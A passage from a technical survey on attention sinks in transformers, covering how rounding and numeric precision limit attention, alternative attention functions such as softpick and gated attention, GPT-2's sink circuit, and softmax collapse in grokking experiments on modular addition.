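where the dots denote rates of change and $g$ is a positive factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident.

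Suppose three tokens start with equal weights and contributions of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.2, so the first token's score rises and the third's falls. The first token now has the largest weight, so its contribution grows fastest and its score rises further. Varre and colleagues prove that its weight tends to 1 and the others' weights tend to 0. Convergence may be slow, since their upper bound on the other weights, relative to the largest, shrinks only like $1/\log t$ with training time $t$.

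The simplified task doesn't require this concentration, because equal weights with suitable values would fit just as well. With squared-error loss, the gradient fades quickly once the output fits its target, and attention becomes only partly concentrated. In the simplified model, sigmoid and ReLU weights without normalisation did not show the same effect, because they lack the comparison with the average.

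If the same token starts with the largest contribution for every query, all queries end up attending to it, which makes it a sink. Varre and colleagues assume this starting condition, so their result better explains why attention would settle on one token than why that token is usually the first. Also, scores and values in a real transformer come from shared matrices, so they can't change independently.

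Experiments with full transformers also support this conclusion. Varre and colleagues trained two-layer models to complete a repeated pair of tokens after a run of random ones, a task for the induction circuit. They counted a head as a sink head if it put more than 90% of its attention on the first token during the random part. Attention functions with positive, normalised weights consistently produced more sink heads than unnormalised functions or those that allowed negative weights. They found a similar contrast between 7-billion-parameter language models with softmax attention and those with sigmoid attention.

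The two accounts are mathematically compatible. Ran-Milo's theorem covers every accurate solution to a task, however it was found, while Varre and colleagues show which solution gradient flow tends toward when several exist. Varre and colleagues' argument still predicts concentrated attention if heads don't need a sink, a case Ran-Milo's theorem doesn't cover.

Comparing softmax with ReLU or sigmoid attention can't show which explanation is right, since both explanations predict fewer attention sinks without normalisation. A better test would keep softmax but add a gate that can multiply a head's output by zero. If the sinks disappeared, the need to switch heads off would be the more likely cause, although the gate also changes how the head trains.

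### How many tokens a head can attend to

Proofs about rounding need a rule for when a number becomes zero. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, subtract the largest score in each row, as real programs do, and then set every exponential of $2^{-p}$ or less to zero. With $p=10$, the cut-off is about 0.00098. Scores of 9, 9, 5 and 1 become 0, 0, −4 and −8 after the subtraction, and their exponentials are 1, 1, 0.018 and 0.0003. The last is set to zero, so the final weights are about 0.495, 0.495, 0.009 and 0.

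This rule alone doesn't limit how many tokens a head can attend to, because tokens tied for the highest score each have an exponential of 1. There is a limit if the program also applies the cut-off to the final weights. With $p=10$, a head that attends equally to 1,000 tokens gives each a weight of 0.001, which is above the cut-off. With 1,024 tokens, each weight is exactly $2^{-10}$ and becomes zero. The head then outputs zero without a sink, because the rounded weights no longer sum to 1.

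Floating-point formats have much smaller cut-offs than their number of fraction bits suggests, because they also have exponent bits. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) bounds the number of non-zero weights by 1 divided by the smallest positive number in the format. Applied to common formats, this gives:

| Format for the final weights | Smallest positive number | Most tokens with non-zero weight |
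|---|---|---|
| FP8 (E4M3) | $2^{-9}$ | 512 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | $2^{-16}$ | 65,536 |
| FP16 | $2^{-24}$ | about 17 million |
| BF16 | $2^{-133}$ | about $10^{40}$ |

Rounding to the nearest number roughly doubles these limits, since weights just above half the smallest positive number round up to it. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) made rougher estimates of about 2,048 tokens for an 8-bit format and $10^8$ for FP16. They concluded that 8-bit language models would generalise poorly to long texts, while 16-bit formats would be more than sufficient.

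That conclusion depends on where a program rounds. The limit in the table doesn't apply to FlashAttention, because it divides only after summing. But if the program stores the sum in too few bits, absorption can still stop it from growing.

Long texts have a second effect in the model that Izzo and colleagues analyse, which multiplies each score by $\log N$, where $N$ is the length of the text. A token whose score was $\gamma$ below the highest then has an exponential of $N^{-\gamma}$, which becomes zero once $N\ge 2^{p/\gamma}$. For $p=10$, that happens at 1,024 tokens if $\gamma=1$ and at about a million if $\gamma=0.5$. Beyond that length, the head averages only the tokens tied for the highest score, a pattern called hardmax attention. Ordinary attention has no $\log N$ factor, so a longer text would not by itself cause this change.

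Izzo and colleagues use hardmax attention to study length generalisation, which means performing well on texts longer than those in training. They prove that if two such one-layer models nearly agree on all inputs up to a certain length, they nearly agree on inputs of every length. Their bound requires this length to be at least $2^{p/\gamma}$, so it grows with the precision $p$. They also note that hardmax behaviour can begin at shorter lengths.

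In one experiment, a one-layer model learned to average the tokens at every fifth position. It gave those positions nearly equal attention and the others almost none. This pattern matches the hardmax assumption, but large learned differences between scores could produce it without any rounding. The experiments varied the task and the training length but not the number format.

### What a rounded transformer can compute

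Theorists usually ask what transformers can compute as inputs grow without limit. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a fixed transformer with fixed precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class of problems that Boolean circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. These circuits are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, unrelated to the circuits that interpretability researchers find in trained models. Deciding whether a text contains more b's than a's is a problem outside AC⁰.

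*Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) describes exactly what fixed-precision transformers with ordinary attention can recognise. They can express rules about whether something occurred earlier, such as "an a came somewhere before this b", and combinations of such rules. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that trained transformers learn to recognise a run of a's followed by equally many b's, which should be impossible under the fixed-precision theory. The theory's limits apply to inputs far longer than those in the experiments.

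Rounding can also break a symmetry. Without a mask or position encodings, reordering a transformer's inputs should only reorder its outputs. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (2026) proves that this fails in floating point, because the order of addition affects the result. Floating-point transformers can still represent every function with this symmetry when the input length is bounded, but not when inputs are long.

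A single bit of precision can matter even for short inputs. *Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer with $p$ bits of precision can check whether two strings of $2p-1$ bits are equal, but one with $p-1$ bits cannot. The result applies to transformers that use fixed-point numbers, which are evenly spaced, and a single head with one-dimensional values.

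This is because all the head's information about the strings passes through two numbers, the numerator and denominator of its softmax average. With $p-1$ bits each, they carry at most $2p-2$ bits, one too few. With $p$ bits each, the numerator can compare the first halves of the strings and the denominator the second halves. The construction also uses overflow, since some mismatches produce infinity, which the next layer detects. For 8-bit numbers, the limit is 15-bit strings for the particular input arrangement in the proof.

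In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) reach a more favourable result by letting the model grow. They construct softmax transformers that can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, by writing out intermediate steps. The transformers' depth and width need to grow only with the logarithm of the maximum number of steps.

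Their construction keeps the residual stream at −1, 0 or 1 and leaves a clear gap $\beta$ between the highest attention score and the next. For $n$ tokens, the softmax weights then differ from hardmax weights by at most $2ne^{-\beta}$ in total. With 1,000 tokens and a gap of 10, this bound is about 0.09. Extra feed-forward blocks move any value within 0.25 of −1, 0 or 1 back to that number, which removes errors before they accumulate. They estimate that BF16 is precise enough for this construction up to about $10^{38}$ tokens, whereas rounding can break some earlier constructions at short lengths even with 32 bits.

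### What training finds

These limits and constructions concern which functions a transformer can represent. They don't show that training will find the right weights. Ran-Milo's theorem is also about representation, but it implies that any training method that solves the task must produce a sink. The result of Varre and colleagues is about training itself, but only for a simplified head in exact arithmetic.

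Chakrabarti and colleagues trained one-layer, two-head models to compare strings, using 10 random seeds, and then reduced the models' precision. For 100-bit strings, average accuracy fell from 100% in FP32 to 94% with 8-bit integers, 71% with 6 bits and 59% with 4 bits, where guessing would give 50%. Further training that took the rounding into account left accuracy nearly unchanged, at 93%, 69% and 60% respectively.

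The theory matches the general trend but not the individual results. According to the bound, 8-bit models of this size can't compare 100-bit strings perfectly, yet they were right 94% of the time. The bound doesn't rule out a 4-bit solution for 15-bit strings, but the 4-bit models scored only 72%, or 78% after further training. A low score can therefore mean that no solution exists at that precision or that training and rounding failed to produce one.

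Brösamle and Eckstein compared the effects of more precision and more layers in transformers trained to solve difficult Sudoku puzzles by imitating a search algorithm step by step. Six-layer models trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens began to fail well before that length. Increasing the depth to eight layers fixed the problem, but keeping six layers and switching from mixed-precision BF16 to full FP32 activations had a negligible effect.

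This is good evidence that 16-bit activations weren't the bottleneck on this task. However, the baseline used mixed precision, not purely 16-bit training. The experiment also measured only whether the models solved the puzzles, not which circuits they used.

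## Language models trained with a different attention softmax

If heads form attention sinks because their weights must sum to 1, language models trained with a different attention function should form fewer sinks. Several research groups have tested this by pretraining models that differ in little besides the attention function. All the alternatives change what attention computes, not just how it is rounded.

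### The alternatives

The table gives the weight that each function assigns to position $j$ in a row with scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$. The last two columns show the results for scores of −1, −2 and −3, which a head might produce when no position is relevant.

| Attention function | Weight on position $j$ | Weights in the example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | $\dfrac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$ | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1 |
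| One added to the denominator | $\dfrac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_k e^{s_k}}$ | 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 | 0.356 |
| Learned sink logit, here $b=3$ | $\dfrac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b}+\sum_k e^{s_k}}$ | 0.018, 0.007, 0.002 | 0.027 |
| Unnormalised sigmoid | $\dfrac{1}{1+e^{-s_j}}$ | 0.269, 0.119, 0.047 | 0.435 |
| Softpick | $\dfrac{\max(e^{s_j}-1,\,0)}{\sum_k \lvert e^{s_k}-1\rvert}$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Gated attention | as softmax | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1, before the gate |

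Gated attention keeps the softmax weights and multiplies the head's output $y$ by a gate, giving $y\odot\sigma(xW)$. Here $x$ is the vector at the attending position, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ returns numbers between 0 and 1.

Adding one to the denominator has the same effect as adding an extra position with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. A head can leave unused attention there without changing its output. The learned sink logit replaces that fixed score with a number $b$ that each head learns, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use this version. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that it amounts to a gate. With $Z=\sum_k e^{s_k}$,

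$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b}+Z}=\frac{e^{s_j}}{Z}\cdot\frac{Z}{e^{b}+Z}=\frac{e^{s_j}}{Z}\cdot\sigma(\log Z-b).$$

The relative weights stay the same, but the head's whole output shrinks when its scores are low compared with $b$. In the example, the gate is 0.027.

Several of these functions need more care in code than softmax does. Subtracting the row maximum $m$ from every score leaves softmax unchanged, but a program that does this and then adds 1 to the denominator computes a different function. It should add $e^{-m}$ instead. In the example, adding 1 would make the weights total 0.60 rather than 0.356.

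### Removing the normalisation

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-style models with about 60 million non-embedding parameters on 5 billion tokens. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. With softmax, 18.2% of heads had a sink and the validation loss was 3.73. With unnormalised sigmoid attention, 0.4% did and the loss was 3.70.

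In another model, trained with the sigmoid weights divided by their sum, sinks returned in 30.2% of heads and the loss was 3.74. The constraint that weights sum to 1 therefore seems to matter more than softmax's exponential.

At 1 billion parameters, sigmoid attention also reduced the share of sink heads, from 45.1% to 2.5%, and left no massive activations, though the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. To measure sinks in the sigmoid models, Gu and colleagues had to rescale the attention weights to sum to 1. This can exaggerate a sink, because weights of 0.003 and 0.001 become 0.75 and 0.25.

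Softmax models also stopped using the first token as a sink when Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero. The extra key became a sink in 73.3% of heads and the first token in none. Massive activations disappeared, and the loss was 3.72. When they instead fixed the extra value vector at a large nonzero length, most of the sinks returned to the first token, so heads apparently need a position that adds almost nothing to their output.

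Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also affects how many sinks a model has. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of sink heads from 18.2% to 41.1%, while the loss worsened to 3.80. This fits the proof by Súkeník and colleagues that sinks often need smaller weights than having each token attend to its own position. Much stronger weight decay damaged training and removed most of the sinks.

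### Softpick

*Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) introduces a function that can give irrelevant positions a weight of exactly zero. Negative scores receive no weight but still count in the denominator, so training can still adjust them. The weights can sum to less than 1, so a head can also output nothing.

A 340-million-parameter model trained on 52 billion tokens had a final training loss only 0.004 higher with softpick than with softmax. Softpick reduced the share of sink heads from 63.4% to zero and the magnitude of the largest hidden value from 240 to 45.

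Softpick did worse in a model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on 104 billion tokens. It again eliminated attention sinks, which appeared in 15.0% of heads with softmax. It also reduced kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the largest hidden values are, from 74,457 to 2,193. But its training loss was 0.12 higher than softmax's, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 17.9, compared with 15.1 for softmax.

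Zuhri and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that irrelevant tokens dilute relevant ones in long texts. If one relevant token has a score of 3 and 1,000 irrelevant tokens have scores of −1, Softpick gives the relevant token a weight of 0.03 and the others zero, so the head's output is close to zero.

The other possible reason is dead heads, meaning heads whose output is almost zero on at least 95% of tokens. These made up 9.1% of heads in the smaller model at the end of training and 20.9% in the larger one. Switching them off completely raised the smaller model's perplexity from 26.5 to 65.4, so some of them were important on the few tokens that activated them. In the larger model, perplexity rose only from 20.9 to 21.5, which suggests that most of its dead heads were wasted capacity.

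The individual attention patterns resemble those of the trigger heads in Ran-Milo's theorem. In the smaller softmax model, head 4 of layer 10 attended mostly to the first token. In the softpick model, the head with the same number attended to no tokens in one text and to a few specific tokens in two others. However, heads with the same number in separately trained models don't necessarily have the same function.

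Zuhri and colleagues also compared several functions in shorter runs of the 340-million-parameter model, each on about 5 billion tokens:

| Attention function | Heads with a sink | Lowest and highest hidden values |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.9% | −271, 179 |
| Softmax over positive scores only | 25.6% | −312, 271 |
| One added to the denominator | 16.4% | −48, 84 |
| Learned sink logit | 8.8% | −36, 107 |
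| Gated attention | 2.0% | −49, 23 |
| Softpick | 0.0% | −59, 25 |

Applying softmax only to the positive scores also gives some positions exactly zero weight, but the remaining weights still sum to 1. Most attention sinks remained with this method, so exact zeros alone don't explain softpick's effect.

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the learned sink logit didn't remove every sink either. The first token remained a sink in several heads, particularly those that put little attention on the learned entry. The developers left the sink logit out of their final model, partly for this reason and partly because it added parameters and complexity.

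### Softpick's output and its gradient

Softpick's denominator sets the size of the attention weights when the model runs and shapes the gradient when it trains. Sood, Singh and Bansal (2026), in *Underscoring the Problem*, separated these two roles. They split the denominator into contributions from positive and negative scores:

$$D^{+}=\sum_{k:\,s_k\ge 0}(e^{s_k}-1),\qquad D^{-}=\sum_{k:\,s_k<0}(1-e^{s_k}).$$

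Softpick uses $D^{+}+D^{-}$ as the denominator for both the output and the gradient. The paper's code could use a different denominator for each. Softpick itself trained successfully from random weights, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why Softpick Fails at Initialization*. The variants that failed had removed or reduced $D^{-}$ in the output denominator.

At the start of training, a score is about as likely to be negative as positive. If scores were independent, the $t$-th position, which can attend to $t$ tokens, would have only negative scores with probability $2^{-t}$. Summed over positions, this gives an average of about one all-negative row of scores per head in each text. In such a row, $D^{+}$ and all the weights are zero, and no gradient reaches the scores.

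Rows whose only positive score is small cause more trouble. If that score is $\eta$ and the program divides by $D^{+}$ plus a small constant $\varepsilon$, the weight is about $\eta/(\eta+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, raising the score from 0 to 0.00001 raises the weight from 0 to 0.91. The slope can reach $1/\varepsilon$, or one million, and such slopes multiply as gradients pass through the network.

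Sood and colleagues measured gradient norms above $10^{12}$ in a 130-million-parameter model, and the loss stayed at the level of random guessing. Keeping $D^{-}$ in the denominator prevents this, because a single score of −1 then adds 0.63 to the denominator, far more than $\varepsilon$.

The failure also depended on the initial weights. Sood and colleagues took a trained softpick model with 340 million parameters and gradually reduced the contribution of $D^{-}$. With 11% of it left, the model still found a number hidden in about 1,000 tokens of filler text 96.7% of the time. Training from random weights with the same 11% produced NaNs within 1,000 steps, even though working weights existed for this function.

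Only one variant besides softpick trained from scratch. It computes the output with $D^{+}+D^{-}$, as softpick does, but leaves $D^{-}$ out of the gradient. In models with 230 million parameters trained on about 8 billion tokens, its loss was 2.86 against softpick's 2.91, and the kurtosis of the hidden values was almost the same. The variant found the hidden number in all 500 tests at about 1,000 tokens, while softpick found it in none. At 130 million parameters, softpick did better, finding the number in 99.8% of tests against the variant's 85.6%.

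Given the same weights, these two models would produce the same output, so any difference in what they learned must come from the gradient or from ordinary variation between runs. Sood and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so the reversal could be chance. If it replicates, showing that a custom attention kernel doesn't affect the learned circuits would require checking its gradients as well as its outputs.

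The experiments also leave it partly unclear why some runs failed. Sood and colleagues never used $D^{+}$ alone as the denominator for both output and gradient, so every variant that removed $D^{-}$ completely from the output also used different denominators for the two. Their analysis predicts that the untested combination would fail as well.

### Heads that can switch themselves off

A gate on softmax attention tests whether heads form sinks because they have no other way to stay silent. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token, on 400 billion tokens. Their results include several useful controls:

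| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest hidden value, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| On the head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| On the output, limited to values from 0.5 to 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |
| On the output, independent of the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |

The attention sink nearly disappeared when a gate could reduce a head's output to almost zero, but stayed almost intact when the gate could at most halve that output. This is good evidence that the need to switch heads off produces most of the sink. Varre and colleagues' explanation remains possible, because a nearly closed gate also weakens the gradient that they say drives the sink.

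The gate on value vectors reduced massive activations much more than it reduced the sink. The gate depends only on the position being read, so a head can't use it to ignore a position for one query and read that position for another. The remaining sink is further evidence that sinks don't require massive activations.

Gating also lowered the perplexity of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 6.18 to 6.13 after 3.5 trillion tokens. It reduced sudden jumps in the training loss and let a deeper version train at a learning rate that made the ungated model diverge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations make training less vulnerable to BF16 rounding errors. Sinks can trigger harmful rounding bias, as in the GPT-2 failure that Qiu and Yao traced. But without a matched run in another number format, it is unknown how much rounding contributed.

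### The circuit behind GPT-2's sink

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* uses 300 short samples of ordinary text, mathematics and code to trace how the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 directs attention to the first token. Measuring how much attention goes there doesn't reveal the mechanism.

GPT-2 adds a learned vector, or bias, to every query and every key. The score from position $i$ to position $j$, before scaling, is therefore

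$$(x_iW_q+b_q)(x_jW_k+b_k)^{\top},$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors at those positions. Multiplying this out gives four terms. One of them, $b_qW_k^{\top}x_j^{\top}$, doesn't depend on $i$, so it makes position $j$ more or less attractive to every query equally. It is unusually large for the first position, for the following reasons:

1. GPT-2 adds a learned position embedding to each token, and the first position has its own.
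2. The feed-forward block in the first layer turns that embedding into a vector with very large values in a few coordinates. These are massive activations.
3. In later layers, the key matrix turns those coordinates into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias.

The researchers tested this account by changing parts of the model as it ran. They measured how much attention tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first position in layers 4 to 11:

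| Change | Attention on first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Give position 1 the embedding of position 2 | 1.7% |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 28 | 3.5% |
| Swap their raw position embeddings at the same point | 55.7% |
| Skip every feed-forward block | 28.3% |
| Zero the three columns of the key matrix that read the massive activations | 36.7% |
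| Zero three random columns | 56.3% |
| Erase the first token's own embedding | 56.1% |

Swapping the processed signals moved the sink to the new position, while erasing the token made almost no difference. The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on position rather than on the word that comes first. This account is incomplete, because without query biases the first position still received 25.1% of the attention, compared with about 3% under an even spread.

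Other models lack some of these parts and still form sinks, so different circuits can produce the same behaviour. Many architectures have no query bias. Gu and colleagues found sinks in 20.4% of heads in a model without position encodings, and other researchers have found them in transformers without feed-forward blocks.

Gu and colleagues found that the first token in Llama 3 8B has a short key vector, which by itself would lower the attention scores. But the key points in nearly the same direction as the queries from other positions, so the scores are still high. A component shared by all queries could have the same effect as GPT-2's query bias, in which case the two models may do a broadly similar calculation with different parameters.

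Two models trained with different numerical choices can have the same share of sink heads but rely on different components, so equal sink measurements don't show that the choice left their circuits unchanged. Repeating the interventions in both models would be a much better test.

### Abstention and noise filtering

*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) compares two ways that changes to attention might help. One is abstention, where a head puts attention on nothing, which a learned sink logit allows. The other is noise filtering, where a head shrinks a value vector based on that vector's content.

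A gate on value vectors does some of both. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two value vectors, and the gates multiply those vectors by 0.1 and 1. The result is

$$0.08\,v_1+0.2\,v_2=0.28\,(0.286\,v_1+0.714\,v_2).$$

The gate has changed the relative contributions of the two vectors and reduced the whole output to 28% of a normal average. A study that measures only the benefit of such a gate doesn't show which effect helped.

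Wang trained models of four sizes with three random seeds each. Models with the same seed shared their training data and its order. The table compares softmax with a learned sink logit:

| Parameters, without embeddings | Training tokens | Loss with softmax | Reduction from the sink logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.2 billion | 4.212 | 0.0185 |
| 50 million | 0.95 billion | 3.540 | 0.0068 |
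| 124 million | 1.6 billion | 3.371 | 0.0052 |
| 350 million | 5.8 billion | 3.029 | 0.0103 |

These gains are small, and the last is uncertain because it varied widely across the three seeds (0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026). Adding a content-dependent gate on the value vectors reduced the loss by another 0.0036 in the smallest models and 0.0089 in the largest. By 350 million parameters, abstention and filtering contributed about equally, which may explain why studies at different scales have given different reasons why gating helps.

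The sink logit had a much clearer effect on attention. In the 350-million-parameter softmax model, 11.1% of attention went to the first position, whose value vectors were 36% as long as typical ones. With the sink logit, the first position received 0.7% of the attention on real tokens, and its value vectors had normal length. The extra entry that the sink logit adds to the softmax received 53% of all attention.

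### A sink missing from the returned weights

Wang also examined gpt-oss-20b, a model with 20 billion parameters and learned sink logits. Half of its 24 layers use full attention and half use a sliding window, which lets each token attend only to nearby text. The full-attention layers put 34% of their attention on the extra entry, and the sliding-window layers put 48%.

Hugging Face's library includes the extra entry when it computes softmax, then drops it before returning the attention weights, so someone inspecting the model won't see it directly. The returned weights in the full-attention layers sum to only 0.66 on average. The model's output is still correct because the extra entry has no value vector.

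This can produce a measurement artefact. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.98 on the extra entry and weights of 0.015 and 0.005 on two tokens. An analyst who rescales the returned row to sum to 1 will see weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so a head that is almost switched off will look strongly focused.

Wang measured the missing attention as 1 minus the sum of the returned weights. Comparisons with ordinary softmax models should include it, because without it gpt-oss-20b appears to have far less idle attention than it does.

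### Useful or spurious?

Researchers disagree about whether sinks do anything useful. One view is that a sink acts as a no-op, letting a head contribute almost nothing when its input contains nothing relevant. Ran-Milo's theorem shows that this is necessary for one kind of task, and the value vectors at the first position are short, as a no-op would require.

The training experiments also support this view. Models stop using the first token as a sink when they have an output gate or an empty extra position, so the first token probably served the same purpose. In Gu and colleagues' tests, removing a learned sink token or learned key and value biases from a trained model greatly reduced its performance. This shows that the trained model depends on its sink, although a different model might not need one.

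Wang tested what abstention protects against by adding unrelated value vectors to the shortest quarter of each head's value vectors. In the 124-million-parameter models, a moderate dose raised the loss by 0.110 with softmax and by 0.021 with a sink logit. The sink-logit model put 20% of its attention on the corrupted vectors, compared with 36% for the softmax model. Some of the softmax model's increase in loss may have come from corrupting the sink itself, since the sink's value vectors are short. If so, the test partly measures how much the model relies on an empty sink.

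The opposing view is that sinks are a by-product of training and have little value of their own. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports an experiment with eight-layer softmax models on a retrieval task. The first token received 31.6% of attention on average when the loss covered every position, but only 4.9% when the loss covered just the final answer. Recall was almost the same, at 32.0% and 33.3% respectively.

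The sink didn't help the first group of models retrieve answers. But those models also had to make predictions at all the other positions, which the recall score doesn't measure, and heads may have needed a no-op there. First-token attention also varied with the random seed. It was 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5% across three runs with the full loss, so even this objective doesn't always produce a strong sink.

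Models without attention sinks can perform as well as models with them, or better. This is evidence against the idea that language modelling requires attention to the first token. It is still compatible with heads needing a way to contribute little or nothing, because sigmoid attention, softpick and output gates all provide another way to do so. This no-op account explains more of the evidence, especially why the sink remained when a gate was limited to values above 0.5.

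Attention sinks can be useful, but they may also make it harder to extend a model to longer texts. Qiu and colleagues found that gated and ungated models performed almost equally on a long-text benchmark at 32,000 tokens, the length used in their last stage of training. After they changed the position encoding to extend both models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. They suspect that the sink adapts poorly to this change, but they have not tested this directly.

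Attention on the first token is not always a no-op. In six of gpt-oss-20b's full-attention layers, the first position receives between 9% and 17% of the attention on real tokens, and its value vectors are 1.1 to 2.9 times the typical length, so the heads in those layers probably read something from it. To tell a no-op from a head that uses the first token, an analyst has to check both the attention weight and the value vector, then test how the output changes when the head can no longer read that token.

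## Experiments on the precision of the training loss

Rounding is easier to isolate in the training loss softmax than in the attention softmax, because researchers can compute the same loss in FP16, FP32 or FP64 without changing anything else. On small arithmetic tasks, the choice of precision can affect how well a model generalises.

### Grokking and the circuit for modular addition

Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a model has reached perfect accuracy on its training data. The standard example is modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The model memorised the training pairs within about 1,400 epochs,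 or passes through the data. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

The trained model places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$. The attention and feed-forward blocks then add the angles of $a$ and $b$. If those angles are $\phi$ and $\psi$, the blocks use identities such as

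$$\cos(\phi+\psi)=\cos\phi\,\cos\psi-\sin\phi\,\sin\psi.$$

The last layer gives each candidate answer $c$ a logit of roughly $\sum_k \alpha_k\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer, while at wrong answers the terms with different frequencies largely cancel.

The main model used five frequencies, and this formula explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of the five from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except these five lowered it by 70%. Four models trained with other random seeds used the same algorithm with different sets of three or four frequencies.

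Nanda and colleagues also found that the circuit forms well before test accuracy rises. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the model's performance on its training data depended increasingly on the key frequencies. Weight decay then removed the memorised solution, and test accuracy jumped. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, their models did not grok.

Nanda and colleagues could produce sudden spikes in a one-layer model's training loss by computing the loss less precisely. They suggested that many gradients rounded to zero, so the optimiser had to handle gradients of very different sizes. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) lists Nanda and colleagues' work among studies that converted logits to FP64 to reduce such rounding errors.

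### How the loss becomes exactly zero

Suppose the correct class $y$ already has the largest logit. After the program subtracts that logit from all the others, the loss for one example is

$$L=\log(1+S),\qquad S=\sum_{k\ne y}e^{z_k-z_y}.$$

The 1 comes from the correct class and $S$ from the wrong ones. As the model becomes more confident, $S$ shrinks, and the calculation fails in the following steps:

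1. The program adds $S$ to 1. Once $S$ is small enough, absorption makes the result exactly 1.
2. The loss is then $\log 1=0$.
3. The gradient for the correct logit should be $\frac{1}{1+S}-1$, a small negative number. The program computes $1-1=0$.
4. The gradient for a wrong logit is $e^{z_k-z_y}/(1+S)$. Its numerator never passes through an addition to 1, so it stays positive.

Prieto and colleagues call this state softmax collapse. Using their FP32 cut-off of $2^{-23}$, a single wrong class disappears from the sum when

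$$e^{-(z_y-z_k)}<2^{-23}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad z_y-z_k>23\ln 2\approx 15.9.$$

Under round-to-nearest, the FP32 threshold is $24\ln 2\approx 16.6$. Barron and colleagues give the same figure, along with about 5.5 for BF16 and 36.7 for FP64. Several wrong classes can raise the required gap, because $S$ includes all of them. With 112 equally unlikely wrong answers, the gap in FP32 would have to reach about 21.4 if the program adds the small terms together before adding 1.

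Barron and colleagues give an example with logits of 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is correct:

| Calculation | Loss | Gradient for the correct logit | Gradient for each wrong logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | $3.0\times10^{-8}$ | $-3.0\times10^{-8}$ | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ |
| Standard FP32 | 0 | 0 | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ |

Unlike the exact gradients, the computed gradients of the loss with respect to the logits don't sum to zero. Training still pushes the wrong logits down but no longer pushes the correct one up.

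Underflow can cause a failure similar to absorption, and *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) treats the two as separate kinds of collapse. In FP32, an exponential underflows to zero only when the gap exceeds 100, so absorption happens much earlier.

### Whether collapse prevents grokking

Prieto and colleagues trained small feed-forward networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. At intermediate dataset sizes, the networks began to generalise, then stopped when a large share of the training examples collapsed. The collapse came earlier with an FP32 softmax than with FP64, and earlier still with FP16. When only 40% of the pairs were used for training, it came before test accuracy improved at all, even with FP64.

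They also tried to cause the same failure artificially. From epoch 6,000, they multiplied the correct class's logit by zero in every training step of a network that was generalising. Generalisation stopped, which supports their explanation. However, the intervention also changes the probabilities of the wrong classes, and real collapse leaves those almost unchanged.

The main method for avoiding collapse was StableMax. Because StableMax grows linearly rather than exponentially, the logits must be far more extreme before the smaller term is lost to rounding. With two classes in FP32, this happens at logits of about 4,095 and −4,095, whereas with softmax it happens once the logits are 16.6 apart. Networks trained with StableMax grokked on modular arithmetic and another standard task without any regularisation, even though their weights grew substantially, so grokking doesn't require weight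 norms to fall.

Prieto and colleagues also asked why the logits grow so large. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by a constant greater than 1 lowers the loss without changing any prediction. For example, doubling logits of 5 and 0 to 10 and 0 reduces the loss from 0.0067 to 0.000045. In many networks, scaling up the weights multiplies the logits in this way, and the updates to the output layer came to point largely in the direction that scales up its weights.

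Their optimiser, ⊥Grad, removes this part of the gradient. For weights $\theta$ and gradient $g$, it uses

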